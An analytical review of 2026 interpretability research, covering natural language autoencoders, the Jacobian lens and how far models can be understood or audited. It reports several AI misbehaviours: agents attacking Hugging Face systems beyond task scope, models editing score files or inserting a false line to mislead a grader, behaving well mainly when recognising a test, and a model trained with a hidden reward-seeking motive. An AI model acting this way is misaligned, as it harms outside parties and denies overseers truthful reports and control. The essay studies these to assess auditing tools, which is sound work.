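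On 26 January, Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could now identify "tens of millions" of features in Claude, and that its researchers had gone on to map circuits for complex behaviour, such as rhyming and reasoning about what other people think.

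Amodei had already put the count at over 30 million in his April 2025 essay, so the new figure of tens of millions is no evidence that it had grown. The earlier figure was also more useful because, unlike the new one, it came with a possible total of a billion or more, which let readers work out a share.

But Amodei's emphasis had changed. In 2025 he stressed that nobody could say precisely why a model chose one word over another. In 2026 he wrote that looking inside a model makes it possible "in principle" to answer questions about why it behaves as it does, such as whether it is saying something it believes is false. He also thought that AI might be only one or two years away from building its own successors without human help. That would be by early 2028, at least two years before he had bet a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive.

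In June, Amodei gave a long interview to Emily Chang of Bloomberg. A transcript page, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), lists the figures he mentioned. The list includes a 20–30% productivity gain from AI, but no estimate of how much of a model anyone understands.

On 25 May, Pope Leo XIV released an encyclical (a formal letter to the Church) about AI. Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican that day and agreed with the Pope that AI models remain "in important ways mysterious even to those of us who train them" (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*).

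Olah also said that his team kept finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling". Its researchers had found structures that resemble results from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that function like joy, fear or grief. He did not know what these meant. In 2021 he had doubted whether anyone could work out what the parts of a large language model did. By 2026 his team had identified many of those parts. Because some of the findings raised questions that nobody could have asked five years earlier, a researcher could know much more about a model and still find it as mysterious as before.

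The news site The Decoder reported the speech with some skepticism, calling it "true to Anthropic's brand" to suggest that language models might be more than statistical systems. Olah had begun the speech by warning that commercial pressure influences every leading AI company, including his own, and he asked for critics who were free of that pressure.

In February, *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (Robinson, 2026) compared efforts to trace a model's circuits to "peering into a house through a keyhole" and said the gap between what models can do and what people understand of them was "only widening". Its main example was AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold2 has predicted more than 200 million of them, but there is no easy way to examine what it learned about how proteins evolved. Robinson had no measure of the gap, which could widen even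 if understanding improved every year.

Some of the researchers Robinson interviewed wanted to avoid the problem by building models easier to understand. Bryon Aragam of the University of Chicago said that people used to think this was impossible for very complex models. He and his colleagues add a small module to an existing model. The module translates what the model has learned into a few controls that a person can recognise and adjust, such as one for colour. This would help someone change how an image looks, but it is much less clear that a few controls could account for a frontier model with millions of features.

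### Turning activations into English

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, and someone then has to work out what each feature means. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method that produces a few paragraphs of English instead. It uses two altered copies of the model under study:

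1. The *verbaliser* receives the model's activations at one layer and one token, and writes a description of them.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. A program measures the squared distance between the originals and the copy. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a smaller distance, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

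If the reconstructor can recover most of the activations from the description alone, the description must contain most of the information in them. The researchers measure this by explained variance, as they do for sparse autoencoders, and the new method reached 0.6–0.8. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries reached a similar figure, at least 0.65, on different models and layers.

The score does not mean that people can understand 60–80% of what a model represents. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the explained variance rose, because the two copies were passing information to each other in a form no person could read. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model was reading, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone. This training alone produced an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, so about half of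 the final score may come from describing text that a person could read directly.

The descriptions also contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that did not include it. Another, about a text on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, as measured by explained variance.

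Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they have no similar check for the statements they most want to read, which are about what the model suspects or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Both rules worked for claims about the text, but it is unknown whether they work as well for claims about the model's reasoning.

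There is better evidence that the descriptions mean roughly what they appear to mean. When the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the explained variance fell only slightly. It would probably have fallen much more if the descriptions were a secret code that depended on exact wording.

They also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did, using Claude Opus 4.6 and the earlier poem in which Claude plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the description to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activations. Claude then often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

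That result could have come from making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers gave Claude instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, Claude became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit contained no number that Claude could repeat, so the description had apparently picked up something that affected the choice.

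The method also helped Anthropic explain a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began to write it, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language question into English but left the answer in the original language. Interpretability helped find the cause of the odd answers, but people had noticed them without it.

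### What Claude suspects but does not write

One use of the method is to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such recognition had made the test results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 hard to trust. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, though Claude never wrote that it was suspicious. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations.

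These figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted. For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from Claude's answers and counted Claude as aware if the description of even one token referred to a test. If one description in a thousand mistakenly referred to a test, these errors alone would make about 5% of conversations count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and say that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

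The comparisons between scores are more reliable. The method flagged two of 50 conversations from Anthropic's own everyday coding work, and both were about designing tests. When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, the score fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The method can also miss awareness that Claude states outright. In the test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than Claude had put into words. The answers ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the sentence where Claude mentioned its suspicion. The suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence.

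### The tenth that Claude can talk about

In July, Anthropic published a study of the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find these concepts with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a very small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to any one prompt and leaves a single table of numbers, J, for that layer. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, they then read an activation h as follows:

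word scores = W · J · h

W is the set of weights the model itself uses to turn its final layer into words. The words with the highest scores are those the activation tends to make the model say at some point.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is among the high-scoring words partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match. Claude therefore seems to use one shared representation of the country for many purposes.

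The study's title comes from a theory of the human brain in which a small "global workspace" makes selected information available to many specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts they found have a similar role in Claude. Anthropic wrote in its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that these concepts account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model.

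The figure of less than a tenth is a share of the variance in the activations, not an estimate of how much people understand. Another experiment indicates that variance can be a poor guide to importance. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. They tried to change its answer by swapping one concept for another, and counted a swap as successful if the new concept became one of Claude's five most likely answers.

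| What they swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own patterns | – | 88% |
| The part of the full concept that the lens can read | 6–7% | 59% |
| The rest of the full concept | about 93% | 5% |

An autoencoder that perfectly reproduced only the last of these parts would have an explained variance of about 0.93, but it would lose most of what allows Claude to name the concept. Most of that would be kept by an autoencoder that reproduced only the readable part, even though its explained variance would be less than 0.1. Eric Ho of Goodfire hoped to raise this kind of score.

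Claude can still do a lot with the other nine-tenths. When Anthropic's researchers removed the readable concepts from Claude's activations, it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish text. When asked, Claude said the language was French, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The lens reveals little about how Claude kept writing in Spanish.

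Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the workspace only approximately. In its basic form, it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. No one knows what determines which concepts enter the workspace.

### What outside experts made of the workspace

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The contributors included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Dehaene and Naccache called the discovery an important step towards interpretability. They also said the model may share a limit with people, who often give mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision.

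Nanda found the main claim convincing. With two junior researchers, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced several of the results, including those on concepts shared between languages, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thought this might be due to mistakes in their set-up or to the weaker model. Their results for two-step questions were inconclusive, because replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate step.

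In his commentary, Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that uses them. The lens finds the variables. It can show that Claude represents "spider" on the way to "8", but not how the network gets from webs to spiders or from spiders to a number of legs. Circuit tracing tries to explain those steps.

Natural language autoencoders have the same limitation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used circuit tracing to make up for it in one case. They gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the tool's result was different. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that Claude relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result.

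Nanda also questioned Anthropic's most worrying experiment with the lens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, the lens gave high scores to words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 normally never blackmails anyone in this test, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed those words in its activations. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda pointed out that suppressing a word also makes the model less likely to write it, and that this alone could change what the model writes next. He still expected part of the effect to be real.

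### Reading a model's reasoning is not the same as explaining it

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. Axios reported his remarks in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, which was largely about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, often called its chain of thought. Another news outlet, The Information, had reported that OpenAI used a new technique in its latest model that may have made this reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputed that, and said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional.

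An incident in July shows why written reasoning is valuable. OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators later read the reasoning of one agent, which had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope. The agent then wrote, as quoted by Axios, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could see what was wrong without interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. Their main difficulty was the amount of text, which forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

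A model can leave something out of its written reasoning. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway, added a line to its program stating that it had not, and wrote nothing about why. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader.

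Written reasoning can also be wrong, as Sam Bowman warned in 2023. The New York Times' *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem* describes a deeper objection from Been Kim, who leads an interpretability team at Google: language models use words that look like ours but express different concepts, so a model's "blue" may not mean what a person's does.

Kim's objection also applies to Anthropic's new methods, since both express activations in words. The reconstruction test only partly answers it, because the reconstructor is a copy of the same model and may share any unusual meaning the verbaliser gives a word. The experiments in which researchers edited the descriptions answer it better. When they changed "reward" to "penalty", Claude's behaviour changed much as a person who understood those words would expect.

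Nanda wrote in his commentary that written reasoning has been so useful because a model can carry out only a limited number of steps while it produces one token. On a hard problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which lets people read them too. As models become more capable, they can do more steps without writing anything, so he did not think that monitoring written reasoning would work forever. He saw tools for reading activations as a complement and a backup.

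If models wrote down less, companies would find it harder to supervise them, but people would know as much about the mechanisms as before. Pachocki's forecast is therefore not an estimate that understanding has declined. "Unknowable", in the Axios headline, is also much stronger than "harder to monitor". The Axios column published around the same time said more carefully that companies don't "fully" understand their models or know "exactly" how they think. In June 2025, the same column had dropped one of those qualifiers.

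That column also quoted a post by Sam Altman previewing the new model: "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." Altman's admission is about AI's effects on the world, most of which would remain uncertain even with a complete account of the mechanisms inside GPT-6 Astra.

### The goal for 2027

Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that "alignment auditing" (investigating whether a model has aims its developers did not intend) "is starting to get really hard". According to Axios, he added that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. His comments suggest that Anthropic's existing tools did not yet catch most problems.

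The company's own test of natural language autoencoders supports him. The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional research paper, which claimed that reward models give higher scores to, for instance, recipes with chocolate in them. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of odd habits.

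Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic. This is an improvement, because earlier successes in this test had depended on access to the training data, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

If a company ran the same audit ten times, and each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would find the motive about 75% of the time. But the attempts would share the same blind spots, and somebody would have to recognise the correct report among nine or so wrong ones. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not the motive behind them.

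The 12–15% figure comes from an auditor searching for one planted motive in one small model, so it does not measure the share of problems that Anthropic can detect. Some motives would be easier to find. When auditors could search the text from the first stage of training, they often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoders did not help. There may be no such documents for a fault that arises on its own.

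Anthropic's researchers also used the new methods outside such games, when they checked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release, and found signs of several things that the models had not put into words. In one case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The word "manipulation" scored highly on the lens as the model typed in the false values. The tools can therefore expose real misconduct, but nobody knows how many cases they missed.

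Nanda did not expect the lens to reliably flag everything important, and he expected many false alarms, but he added that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". He thought the lens would be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators could then test by other means. The published results of 2026 also do not meet the lower bar of being able to "reliably detect most model problems".

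Anthropic's description of its interpretability team has moved in the direction Google DeepMind took in 2025. Anthropic says the team's early work focused on mapping mechanisms, and that the team now increasingly applies its methods to real models to learn why they behave as they do. This suits the 2027 goal, which requires detection rather than a full explanation.

Natural language autoencoders are also hard to use at scale, because they write hundreds of tokens about every activation they read. At 300 tokens per activation, describing a 1,000-token answer at a single layer would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every token of a long conversation, or to use them for large-scale monitoring while a model is in training. Investigators therefore have to choose where to look, and they are likely to choose places where something already seems wrong.
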